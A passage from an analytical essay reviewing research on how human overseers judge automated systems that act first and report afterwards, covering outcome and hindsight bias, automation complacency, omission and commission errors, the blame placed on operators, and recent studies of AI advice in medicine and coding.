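Only 44 participants said that the outcome should not count. They showed the bias too (*d* = 0.64), though the estimate is rough because the group was so small (confidence interval 0.21 to 1.08). Most of the others thought that outcomes should count, with averages above 4 on a five-point scale, whereas nearly all the students in Baron and Hershey's first experiment had said they should not. So most people in the replication were following their own standard, but it is one that decision analysts reject.

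*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers by more than 2,000 people to over 500 questions, includes a version of the same case. People rated the decision 1.66 on average after success and 0.88 after failure, and a later round of questions gave similar results. The failed operation appears to have had a lower stated risk (2%) than the successful one (8%). If so, people gave the lower rating to the decision that was better on the stated odds.

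### When a result is real evidence

Baron and Hershey point out that a result is fair evidence about a decision when the person judging it does not know everything the decision-maker knew. A result can also teach people about the odds in similar cases when they don't already know those odds, just as drawing a card from an unfamiliar deck gives some information about what the deck contains. The overseer of an automated system is usually in this position, because nobody knows exactly how reliable the system is.

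Suppose that a system is either sound, in which case 95% of its actions turn out well, or flawed, in which case 80% do. The overseer starts out thinking that the two are equally likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that the system is sound after one good result:

(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.475 ÷ 0.875 ≈ 54%

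The same formula covers other results:

| What the overseer has seen | Chance that the system is sound |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| One good result | 54% |
| Ten good results in a row | 85% |
| One bad result | 20% |

A single good result is weak evidence that a system is sound, because a flawed system produces good results almost as often. A bad result is much stronger evidence of a flaw, because flawed systems produce bad results four times as often as sound ones (20% against 5%). It takes about eight good results to offset one bad one.

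An overseer shows bias when a result changes their opinion of the system more than these figures justify. Becoming 80% sure that the system is flawed after one bad result is correct reasoning, but becoming 99% sure is an overreaction, and so is declaring the system sound after a single good night. If the overseer already knew for certain that the system was sound, one bad result should not change their opinion, since even a sound system fails one time in twenty.

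The calculation has two limits. First, it concerns the system's overall reliability, not the quality of a particular decision. If a system had good grounds for thinking a building was empty, it had them even if a visitor turned out to be asleep in a side room. Second, the calculation treats every result as an independent test. Ten nights without incident in an empty building hardly test a door lock, because even a badly flawed lock cannot trap people who are not there.

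### Trust in an automated aid

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, used a memory task to test whether people overreact to results when they judge a machine. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures and then completed 40 trials. In each trial, they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, an automated aid recommended one of the two, and they made a final choice. After learning whether that choice was correct, they rated their trust in the aid on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and participants knew only that it was imperfect.

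The aid only gave advice and the participant always made the final choice, so this was not a test of a system that acts first. The design is still useful because there were only two pictures to choose from, so anyone who learned whether the final choice was right could also work out whether the aid had been right. The final result therefore provided no further evidence about the aid.

| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
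|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |

The first two rows show the outcome bias. The aid made the same mistake in both, but participants lost more trust when they followed the bad advice and got the answer wrong than when the mistake did no damage (*d* = 0.36). After correct advice, the final result did not significantly affect how much trust rose. Yang and colleagues suggest that participants whom the aid saved from a wrong answer gave it too little credit, to protect their self-esteem.

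The bias after bad advice may have another explanation. Participants chose whether to follow the aid, so the trials in which they followed it may have differed from the others. For instance, they may have followed the aid when they trusted it more, so their trust could then drop further.

Wrong advice also changed trust more than right advice did. When the participant's first and final choices were both wrong, trust fell by 4.2 points if the aid was wrong and rose by only 1.6 if it was right (*d* = 0.66). When both choices were right, the corresponding changes were a fall of 3.7 and a rise of 1.2 (*d* = 0.62). A larger reaction to failure does not prove bias, because one error can be stronger evidence about an aid than one success. Suppose an aid is equally likely to be 90% or 70% reliable. One correct recommendation raises the chance that it is 90% reliable from 50% to 56%, while one wrong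 recommendation lowers that chance from 50% to 25%. A trust rating is not a probability, so this calculation cannot settle whether participants changed their trust too much.

Despite the bias, participants could still tell good aids from poor ones. After the last trial, average trust was 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. Participants had 40 trials with immediate feedback, so small errors of judgement could average out, which can't happen for an overseer who hears about a serious failure once a year.

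*Ain't blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025), a more recent experiment, comes closer to testing how people judge a decision handed over to a machine. One participant delegated a risky investment to another, who could decide alone or use an algorithm. The first participant then rewarded or penalised the second, in some cases knowing the outcome and in others not. The experiment found a significant outcome bias both when the second participant had decided and when the algorithm had. Because the reward or penalty went to the person who had used the algorithm, the experiment does not measure what people thought of the algorithm itself.

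### Near misses

Some results are hard to class as good or bad. For example, the east door might lock at 22:00 with a cleaner still inside, but the cleaner happens to be carrying a key and walks out. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) uses the term "near-miss" for events like this, in which chance helped to avert a failure.

In one study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss in which luck prevented failure, or a failure. The manager with the near miss got much the same ratings as the successful one, and both managers' ratings differed significantly from those of the manager who failed.

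In further experiments, people with information about a near miss chose a riskier option than people without it. Dillon and Tinsley's analysis suggests that these people felt the risk was lower but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. That would mean they were not simply learning from the evidence in the way the calculation above describes. An overseer could therefore quote the correct odds and still have become too relaxed about them.

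If the guard counts the cleaner's escape as another good result, his confidence that the system is sound rises from 50% to 54%, whereas counting it as a failure lowers his confidence to 20%. The right figure depends on how often sound and flawed systems produce near misses, which he probably does not know. But if flawed systems produce them more often, the escape should lower his confidence, so counting it as a success moves his confidence in the wrong direction.

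People's response also depends on how they interpret the event. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger and take more risk. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a later study of NASA, co-written by Peter Madsen, which found that people recognised more near misses when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency, and when leaders emphasised the project's significance.

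All of this assumes that people have the facts. If the notice reads only "east door locked, no incident", the guard cannot tell the cleaner's night from an uneventful one.

### Who gets the blame

People tend not to review decisions that turn out well. Baron and Hershey remark that people do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that had good results. Focusing on failures is a sensible use of limited time, since failures are more informative, but it leaves bad decisions with good results unexamined. The flawed system in the example above gets a good result 80% of the time, so an overseer who looks only into its failures will never examine 80% of its decisions.

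After a failure, by contrast, people start looking for what went wrong, and in hindsight whoever was supposed to be watching can look careless for having missed the warning signs.

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 illustrates both reactions. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, recounts that a clogged pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, but the managers chose to keep the reactor running. On 28 March, workers trying to clear the blockage accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as planned, but a relief valve jammed open and water drained out. The operators thought there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

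Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission later described systemic problems at the plant but also concluded that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Yet the control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which misleadingly stayed full throughout.

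Elish calls people in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology. Another of Elish's cases is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver monitored it from the wheel. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the victim, as *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out. The paper describes the same pattern in current AI, where keeping a "human-in-the-loop" can shift liability from the provider to users and contractors.

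Elish argues that the operators at Three Mile Island received attention out of proportion to their control, though she does not deny that they made the accident worse. She examines a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so her evidence shows that this can happen but not how often.

Experiments on blame have had conflicting results. In four studies, reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,800 people to imagine a two-member team at a bank that made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The scenarios left unclear which member was at fault. Participants held the human 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, apparently because they saw the AI as less autonomous. This was true even when they imagined themselves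 as the human. The studies were not preregistered, and every scenario concerned bank loans.

*Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) found nearly the reverse for people who delegated a task. When the result was bad, others judged them less harshly if they had delegated to a machine rather than a person, but when the result was good, the choice between machine and person made no difference. In the replication by Aiyer and colleagues, participants held the physician or patient more responsible for a success than for a failure, so a bad result does not always increase the responsibility people assign.

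The difference may lie in the human's role. Nyilasy and colleagues described a person who shared the work with the AI, while *Hiding Behind Machines* concerned a person who handed it over. The overseer of an act-first system may have done neither, if somebody else installed the system and it acts before the overseer knows about it. Such a system may also look more autonomous than a teammate, so by Nyilasy and colleagues' explanation, people should blame the human less. But checking the system is the overseer's job, which gives people a reason to blame the overseer that neither experiment tested.

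In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated drone while an AI system restricted their options. The paper recommends that designers preserve the conditions for moral responsibility, which include knowing what is happening and having the power to affect it. When a door locks on a visitor at 22:00 and the guard first hears about it at 07:00, he neither knows about it nor can affect it during the night. It is fair to hold him responsible for the timer's settings, if he chose them, and for how quickly he lets the visitor out.

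## Why do people check less when a system acts on its own?

If a system acts on a door and tells a guard hours later, he cannot oversee the door during those hours, but he can check the system afterwards by reading the notice, looking at the camera, and searching for things the system missed. Experiments with simulated aircraft and control rooms suggest that people do too little of this checking when a machine is usually right.

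### Measuring complacency

Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) write in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* that most definitions of automation complacency require both that people check too little and that performance suffers as a result.

Many researchers measure complacency by counting the failures that people miss or timing how long people take to respond to them. Both methods require a failure, so they can't detect a guard who ignores every message while the system makes no mistakes. They can also make a guard who checks at sensible intervals look complacent for missing a fault that comes and goes between two checks. Merritt and colleagues consider it somewhat circular to infer complacency only from errors, because errors are supposed to be its consequence.

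Alternatively, researchers can record what people look at, with an eye tracker or by making them click to reveal each reading, and compare this with what they should have looked at. This method can reveal complacency even when the machine is working perfectly, but it requires a standard for how much checking is enough.

### Competition for attention

Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published an influential experiment on complacency in 1993. They varied how reliable the automation was and whether people had other work to do while they monitored it. According to Merritt and colleagues, people with several tasks were most complacent when the automation's reliability was high and constant. When monitoring was the only task, reliability made no difference to complacency.

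In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey attribute complacency to how people divide their attention. When manual tasks compete with an automated one, people favour the manual tasks and check the automated one less. Complacency occurred in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. Parasuraman and Manzey think automation bias depends on similar processes.

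This could affect someone overseeing a system that acts first. For example, a guard might have to deal with visitors while monitoring doors that lock automatically. If he can't do both, the doors are the obvious thing to neglect, because they lock whether or not he pays attention, while visitors have to wait for him.

Making the automated task easier to see does not seem to solve the problem. Merritt and colleagues mention two studies in which moving it to the centre of the screen did not eliminate complacency. People can apparently have the right information in front of them and still not attend to it.

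### Errors of omission and commission

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error that people make with automated aids. An *omission error* is failing to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it. A *commission error* is following a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they tracked a moving target with a joystick, reported passing points on a map, and responded when gauges went into the red. Half had an aid that alerted them to events and gave instructions for responding. Out of 100 events, the aid gave no alert for six and the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew the aid was imperfect and their instruments were always right.

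Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag. Students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, so the events were not hard to spot. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

Both errors take a different form when the machine has already acted:

| Error | System that advises | Act-first system |
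|---|---|---|
| Omission | It forgets to suggest locking the west door, and so does the guard | It fails to lock the west door and sends no notice, and the guard assumes that the door is locked |
| Commission | It wrongly suggests locking the east door, and the guard locks it | It wrongly locks the east door, and the guard reads the notice and leaves it locked |

When a system acts first, the guard makes either error by doing nothing. These errors are hard to study from records, because the records look the same whether the guard examined the notice and agreed with it or never opened it.

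Skitka's figure for commission errors also may not carry over to systems that act first. Skitka later investigated whether people follow wrong instructions partly because they prefer doing something to doing nothing. If so, that preference might make an overseer more willing to reverse an action the system has already taken.

### What happens as machines take over more of a task

Researchers often divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. A system has a higher *degree of automation* if it does more within a stage or takes over later stages. An act-first system takes over even the last stage.

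A 2014 meta-analysis of earlier studies by Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that as the degree of automation rises, people have less work and routine performance improves, but they cope worse when the automation fails. They also lose *situation awareness*, their grasp of what is happening and what is about to happen. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

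#### Air traffic control

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues tested the effect with 204 students in an air traffic control simulation (*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, 2025). For half the students, software highlighted conflicts, which were pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students decided whether to move one. For the other half, the software moved an aircraft itself and added an entry to an event log, so this version was an act-first system. Both versions missed six of the 30 conflicts, which the students had to catch themselves.

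Students with the act-first system took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts (*d* = 0.46), but they did not resolve significantly fewer of them. A 12-second delay could matter a great deal in real air traffic control, though it would hardly matter for a locked door.

This is unusually direct evidence about a system that acts and then reports, but it covers only omission errors, because the log contained no entry for a conflict the software had missed. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of acting first. The students with highlighting had to keep judging pairs of aircraft, so they may have been quicker because they were already doing the job. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, so the experiment cannot show whether losing it caused the delay.

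Students trusted the act-first system considerably more than the highlighting (*d* = 0.95), but this may not explain why they were slower with it. Across both systems, students were more likely to catch a missed conflict when their trust had risen above their own average. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that rising trust may mean a person has learned to predict what the software will do. They could not replicate their earlier finding that rising trust slowed people down.

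#### A simulated space capsule

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, compared more degrees of automation. They trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated space capsule's life-support system, in which valves leaked or jammed, and to find each fault and order the right repair. Three groups of 14 had a software aid and were warned to check its diagnoses. The aid diagnosed every fault correctly until it got one wrong.

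| What the aid did | Students who got this fault wrong |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no aid) | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosed the fault | 6 of 14 |
| Also recommended actions | 7 of 14 |
| Also carried out the actions once the student approved | 5 of 14 |

Having any aid made students much more likely to get the fault wrong, but how much the aid did made no significant difference. Groups of 14 are too small to rule out a moderate difference. Even the most automated aid waited for approval, so none of these groups worked with a system that acted first.

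The most automated aid had other drawbacks. Students who used it accepted correct diagnoses after about 21 seconds, while the other two groups took about 28 seconds to accept the same diagnoses. They also skipped more of the checks that required them to operate the controls. When everyone had to work without an aid again, students who had used the most automated one were slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level in range than they had been at the start, though their ability to diagnose faults did not suffer. Students who had used the other aids had become better at keeping the oxygen level in range.

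#### Looking without seeing

Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, only seven had skipped a necessary check. The other 11 had opened all the readings needed to spot the aid's mistake. Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace.

Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had looked at the readings without taking them in. In a second experiment, with 88 students, they stopped the simulation right after the aid's wrong diagnosis and asked what the students had seen. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis, and five of them had made all the necessary checks. Four of those five could not correctly report the readings, including three who remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the diagnosis, when the real flow was much lower.

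These numbers are small, but they show a weakness in measuring complacency by what people look at. If the guard had to open each notice and view the camera image, his record of checks would be perfect, but he could still fail to notice the visitor.

#### Results that do not fit

Manzey and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which wrong advice did more harm when the automated aid did more of the task. In one, by Sarter and Schroeder, pilots in a simulator dealt with ice on the aircraft. A wrong message about the ice's location made their decisions worse, and the effect was stronger when the message also recommended a response.

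A 2002 study by Lorenz and others found the opposite in a similar space-capsule task. It compared an aid that recommended repairs with one that carried them out unless the person vetoed them. People with the more automated aid spent more time checking its diagnoses and coped better after it failed completely. Manzey and colleagues caution that the veto aid gave people a fixed period to check, whereas people with the other aid were under different time pressure. People with the veto aid may have checked more because they had nothing else to do until the time ran out.

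The evidence for the lumberjack effect is therefore stronger when people have to take over after a failure than when they have to spot a wrong decision by the machine. Someone who oversees a system by reading its notices needs to spot wrong decisions.

### The cost of checking

People may also check less because checking is hard work. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviews research from several fields, with a focus on health care, and lists workload, task complexity and time pressure among the factors that influence automation bias.

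Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found automation bias in people with only one task, typically when they had to make a diagnosis and the machine's answer was hard to verify. This casts doubt on the view that the bias occurs only when people have several things to do. Lyell and Coiera selected 40 studies from 890 papers and rated how hard it was to verify the machine's output in each task. Few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition, so the evidence is uneven.

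The space-capsule experiment fits this account. Students made 97.6% of the necessary checks when verifying a diagnosis took only two readings, 93.1% when it took three or four, and 91.1% when they also had to try out the controls.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), incorrect computer advice increased omission errors by 24.5% to 33.3%, depending on the version of the task, and led to commission errors in more than half of cases. Neither interruptions nor more complex tasks made a difference. This fits less well with the idea that people check less when checking is harder, but a complex task does not necessarily make the advice hard to verify. A doctor may need to weigh a dozen facts to choose a drug, but read only one reference page to find out that the computer's warning is wrong.

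Van Rooy cites two reviews for his remedies, one by Goddard and colleagues and one by Lyell and Coiera. They are relevant to his worry that officials will not scrutinise the system, but not to his worry that the outcome will look predictable, because neither set out to measure hindsight bias.

Correcting a mistake can take effort even after someone has found it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Systems that act first tend to make correcting an action harder than accepting it, because the overseer can accept it by doing nothing but may have to walk across a building or call a bank to reverse it. An overseer who expects a reversal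 to be troublesome also has less reason to check whether the action was wrong.

### Is it rational to check less?

Checking a system less can be the right decision if it rarely fails and the overseer has other work, as Parasuraman and Manzey acknowledge in their review. To deal with that objection, Manzey and colleagues used an idea from a 2000 paper by Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who proposed comparing how much people check with a model of how much they should. By this standard, missing a failure doesn't prove that someone was complacent, because even ideal checking can miss some failures.

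A simple calculation shows what such a standard might look like. Suppose the guard checks the doors every *T* hours and each check costs *c* in time and effort. The system makes λ mistakes per hour on average, and each mistake does harm worth *h* per hour until the guard finds it. Since a mistake can happen at any point between two checks, it lasts *T*/2 hours on average. The total cost per hour is

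*c*/*T* + λ*hT*/2

which is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c*/λ*h*)

Say that a check costs $1, the system traps someone once every 200 hours, and each hour of being trapped counts as $100 of harm. The best interval is then two hours:

| Time between checks | Cost of checking per hour | Expected harm per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $4.00 | $0.06 | $4.06 |
| 2 hours | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
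| 10 hours | $0.10 | $2.50 | $2.60 |

If the best interval between checks is two hours, a guard who keeps to it is not complacent, even though a trapped visitor will wait an hour on average. Checking only every ten hours is complacent, even if nobody gets trapped that week. If the system becomes four times as reliable, the best interval only doubles, to four hours, because it grows with the square root of reliability. A guard who reduces checks in proportion to the error rate therefore checks too rarely.

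The formula assumes that the guard knows the error rate, that every check finds every mistake, and that the harm continues until he acts. If the system has sent money abroad and nobody can get it back, a check can only help prevent the next loss, so the overseer may have less incentive to look at the actions that matter most.

Participants in the experiments made both sensible and excessive cuts in checking. Over time, the students in the capsule stopped looking at readings that were useful but not essential, while still checking about 93% of the essential ones. Manzey and colleagues describe this as an optimisation, since it saved effort without making the diagnoses less safe. Skipping essential checks when they were laborious is harder to defend. However, Manzey and colleagues' standard is stricter than the formula because it counts everything needed to verify a diagnosis, whether or not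 full verification is worth the effort.

Skitka's results are also mixed. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it, so relying on it paid off overall. It would have been a bad bargain only if the events the aid got wrong were much more important than the rest. But the students did not neglect their instruments because they overrated the aid. It alerted them to 94% of events, and they put the figure at about 81%. By their own estimate they had more reason to check than they really did. (They gave the estimate at the end, so they may have trusted the aid more while they were using it.)

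### Evidence from current AI

Most of these experiments used simple software that followed a script. More recent studies find similar errors with AI, although the size of the effect varies greatly.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeat the task two weeks later with estimates from a working AI model. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic tests. The experts' average error fell with the AI, but in 38 of the 560 judgements (7%) they changed a correct answer to an incorrect one that agreed with the AI. That was slightly more than the 29 in which correct advice from the AI led them to change an incorrect answer to a correct one.

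In half of the trials the experts had only ten seconds. The time limit did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it raised the average error of the resulting estimates from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

The 7% figure may overstate the AI's effect. Nobody repeated the task without AI, and tumour estimates vary a lot, so some experts might have changed their answers anyway. The figure also understates how often experts made this kind of error when it was possible, because the 560 judgements include many in which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start.

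*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a much larger effect in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers made up the suggestions, so these results don't show how often a real product would mislead radiologists.

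In both medical studies, the AI gave advice and the doctor decided. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent that was closer to an act-first system, because it applied its changes directly to a file when someone asked for a new feature. Thirty-six people used it to complete six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and contained a defect that the checks missed in two. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

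Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The study had no group that wrote the code by hand, so it cannot show how many of these defects people would have missed in their own work.

The study does show where the checking failed. Participants went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 cases the extra check was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. One defect made a billing program ignore refunds. Running the example did not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of these they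 did not recognise what it meant, like the students in the capsule who looked at the right readings and missed the problem.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

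The second capsule experiment found a more lasting effect. Of the 44 students who had seen the aid make a mistake, two accepted its final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. Among the students who used the aid longest, those who had seen an early mistake still checked more thoroughly throughout the next 20 correct diagnoses, even as their trust recovered. The students had a fixed set of readings to check each time, whereas the programmers had to work out what might be wrong with every new task.

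## Does being told afterwards make these effects worse than being asked or warned?

People misjudge outcomes they already know, and they check too little when a machine is usually right. Neither tendency is evidence that systems that act first are worse than systems that ask for approval or give a warning. For example, a guard who approves a system's request in the evening to lock the east door can also learn the next morning that a visitor spent the night in the lobby, and feel that it was bound to happen.

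Van Rooy does claim that not being involved makes hindsight bias more likely, but the reasoning takes up only a couple of sentences. Spelled out, it needs four steps:

1. The overseer made no forecast, because the system acted before anyone had to think about the action.
2. The notice brings the action and its result together, so the overseer never considers the action without knowing how it turned out.
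3. Because overseers were not involved, they become certain afterwards that they would have predicted the result or decided differently.
4. This certainty, together with trust in the system, makes them examine the decision less.

Van Rooy states the step about involvement, but says only one thing about scrutiny, which is that policy makers may assume the system is infallible. The steps about forecasts and notices are a reconstruction, included because it is hard to see why involvement would matter without them.

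### Having no forecast

Most overseers of act-first systems probably have no forecast on record. They therefore can't show the memory component of hindsight bias, which is misremembering an earlier forecast, but they can still come to see the outcome as inevitable or foreseeable.

Making a forecast may not protect people from hindsight bias. People who estimated the chances of events before President Nixon's trips later misremembered their estimates as closer to what happened. A written forecast at least lets people discover this error, if someone keeps it and looks at it again.

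Asking people for approval also doesn't ensure that they form an expectation. Under *management by consent*, the machine proposes an action and carries it out only if the person agrees. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 airline pilots to fly eight simulated descents in a Boeing 757. Each descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction from air traffic control had incompatible goals or because the automated systems carried it out inappropriately.

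The pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so didn't stop actions they should have stopped. They did particularly badly when the fault lay in how the automation carried out the instruction, and were most likely to miss such a fault when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the system and to pilots finding it hard to predict what the system would do next. The experiment didn't test automation that acts first and informs pilots afterwards, and they might have done even worse under that arrangement. But it does show that people can consent to an action without a useful forecast of what the system will do.

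An overseer can also make a forecast without being asked about each action. The guard could write down in January how many people he expects the timer to trap that year. So whether a forecast exists depends on the overseer's habits as well as the level of automation.

### Action and result in one message

A notice can combine the action and the result only if it arrives after the result is known, and some act-first systems report much earlier. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) describes a screen for people who supervise several search drones at once. If a drone detects mist, it starts to fly lower and slower, and the screen shows the event, the action and the reason. The search is still going on, so the supervisor can judge the decision before anyone knows whether the drone will find the missing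 person, and can also suspend the behaviour.

Early notices can arrive faster than people can read them. In a design exercise, 26 students watched recordings of simulated drone missions, and 83% could not understand or verify all the simultaneous events. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang responded by showing the detailed explanation only when the drone's confidence in its decision fell below a threshold. Otherwise, a coloured border showed the supervisor that the drone was acting on its own.

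This gives the supervisor less to read, but it also hides the explanation when a drone is wrong but its confidence is high. In one of the recordings, a drone mistook a ball for a person and began to track it. If its confidence had been above the threshold, the new design would have shown the supervisor only the border, the map and the video.

People who approve an action also learn its result eventually, but they first spend some time not knowing it. That time may not help much, since the people who made forecasts about Nixon's trips also had a period of uncertainty and still showed the bias. The information people see when they make the judgement may matter more. In the experiment by Salmen and colleagues, the bias almost disappeared when participants saw the same scenario again without the outcome. A late notice that showed the action and the reason on one page and the result on the next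 might therefore reduce the bias, although participants in that experiment were also told to try not to use the outcome.

### Involvement and certainty

A plausible argument supports Van Rooy's claim about involvement. A guard who approved locking a door cannot easily say later that he would have left it open, because his approval is on record. A guard who was only notified can say after a bad result that he would have left it open, or after a good result that he would have locked it too, because nothing on record contradicts him.

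Research on control over outcomes supports Van Rooy only for bad results, which people with some control have more reason than bystanders to call unforeseeable. After a good result, the guard who approved the lock has a reason to claim he saw it coming, so he could show as much hindsight bias as the guard who was only informed, or more.

People without a stake or a prior view might also show less hindsight bias, if the bias depends on being surprised and looking for an explanation. An official who had no expectations about a vaccination programme may not be surprised by the notice, and one who does not care about the programme may not try to explain what happened. Either official might then not feel they had known all along.

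People can show hindsight bias even when they have no stake in the outcome. Fischhoff's students had nothing to gain from a war in Nepal in 1814 and were unlikely to know about it, but learning an outcome still raised their estimates of how likely it had been. Knowing little may even increase the bias, because in the RAFT model an outcome changes people's judgements more when they have more gaps to fill. An overseer who knows little and cares little could therefore be more or less biased than one who knows and cares more.

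Van Rooy's scheme does not settle whether being told afterwards makes these effects worse. It lists hindsight bias only for the level where the system informs people afterwards. People are even less involved when a system is fully automated, but the main risk Van Rooy names for that level is that they lose touch with how the system works. This difference would make sense if both the notice and the lack of involvement contributed to hindsight bias, but even when a system doesn't notify officials, they can learn its results from newspapers or complaints.

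Holmberg and colleagues argue that people reason backwards from a finished answer. If so, the effects would depend on whether people are given the machine's conclusion, rather than on whether they are asked or told afterwards. A guard who reads "Building empty. Lock the east door?" starts from the machine's conclusion, just like a guard who reads "Building empty. East door locked."

Some designers try to avoid this by making people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's answer. Holmberg and colleagues argue that even then, the person's analysis and the machine's remain separate, so the person still has to make sense of the answer afterwards. If they are right, the important difference is whether the system helps people analyse a problem or gives them a conclusion. Asking for approval and acting first would then have much the same weakness, except that someone asked for approval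 can still prevent the action.

### Certainty, trust and scrutiny

Certainty after the event is more likely to end an inquiry when the result was good than when it was bad. An official who thinks "I would have done the same" has no reason to examine how the system reached its decision. If officials decide that a failure was obvious, they are likely to ask why nobody prevented it, though they may look in the wrong place or blame the wrong person.

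It is doubtful that people trust automation more when it acts first. In the air traffic simulation by Griffiths and colleagues, students trusted software that moved aircraft by itself more than software that only highlighted conflicts. But in a 2007 experiment by Ericka Rovira and others on simulated command-and-control decisions, people trusted automation more when it had less autonomy.

More trust may not mean less checking either, since rising trust went with catching more of the missed conflicts in the air traffic simulation.

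### Four ways to explain a car's actions

One experiment compared telling people before the system acted, telling them afterwards and asking them, although there may be newer ones. In *Look who's talking now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) put 32 people in a driving simulator built around a real car. The simulated car drove itself. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, and the car responded to three unexpected events in each drive.

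| Drive | When the car spoke | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Never | None |
| Explanation before | 7 seconds before it acted | "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." |
| Explanation after | Within 1 second after it acted | "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes." |
| Request for approval | Before it acted, with a request 7 seconds after the explanation | "Unclear lane lines, reroute?" |

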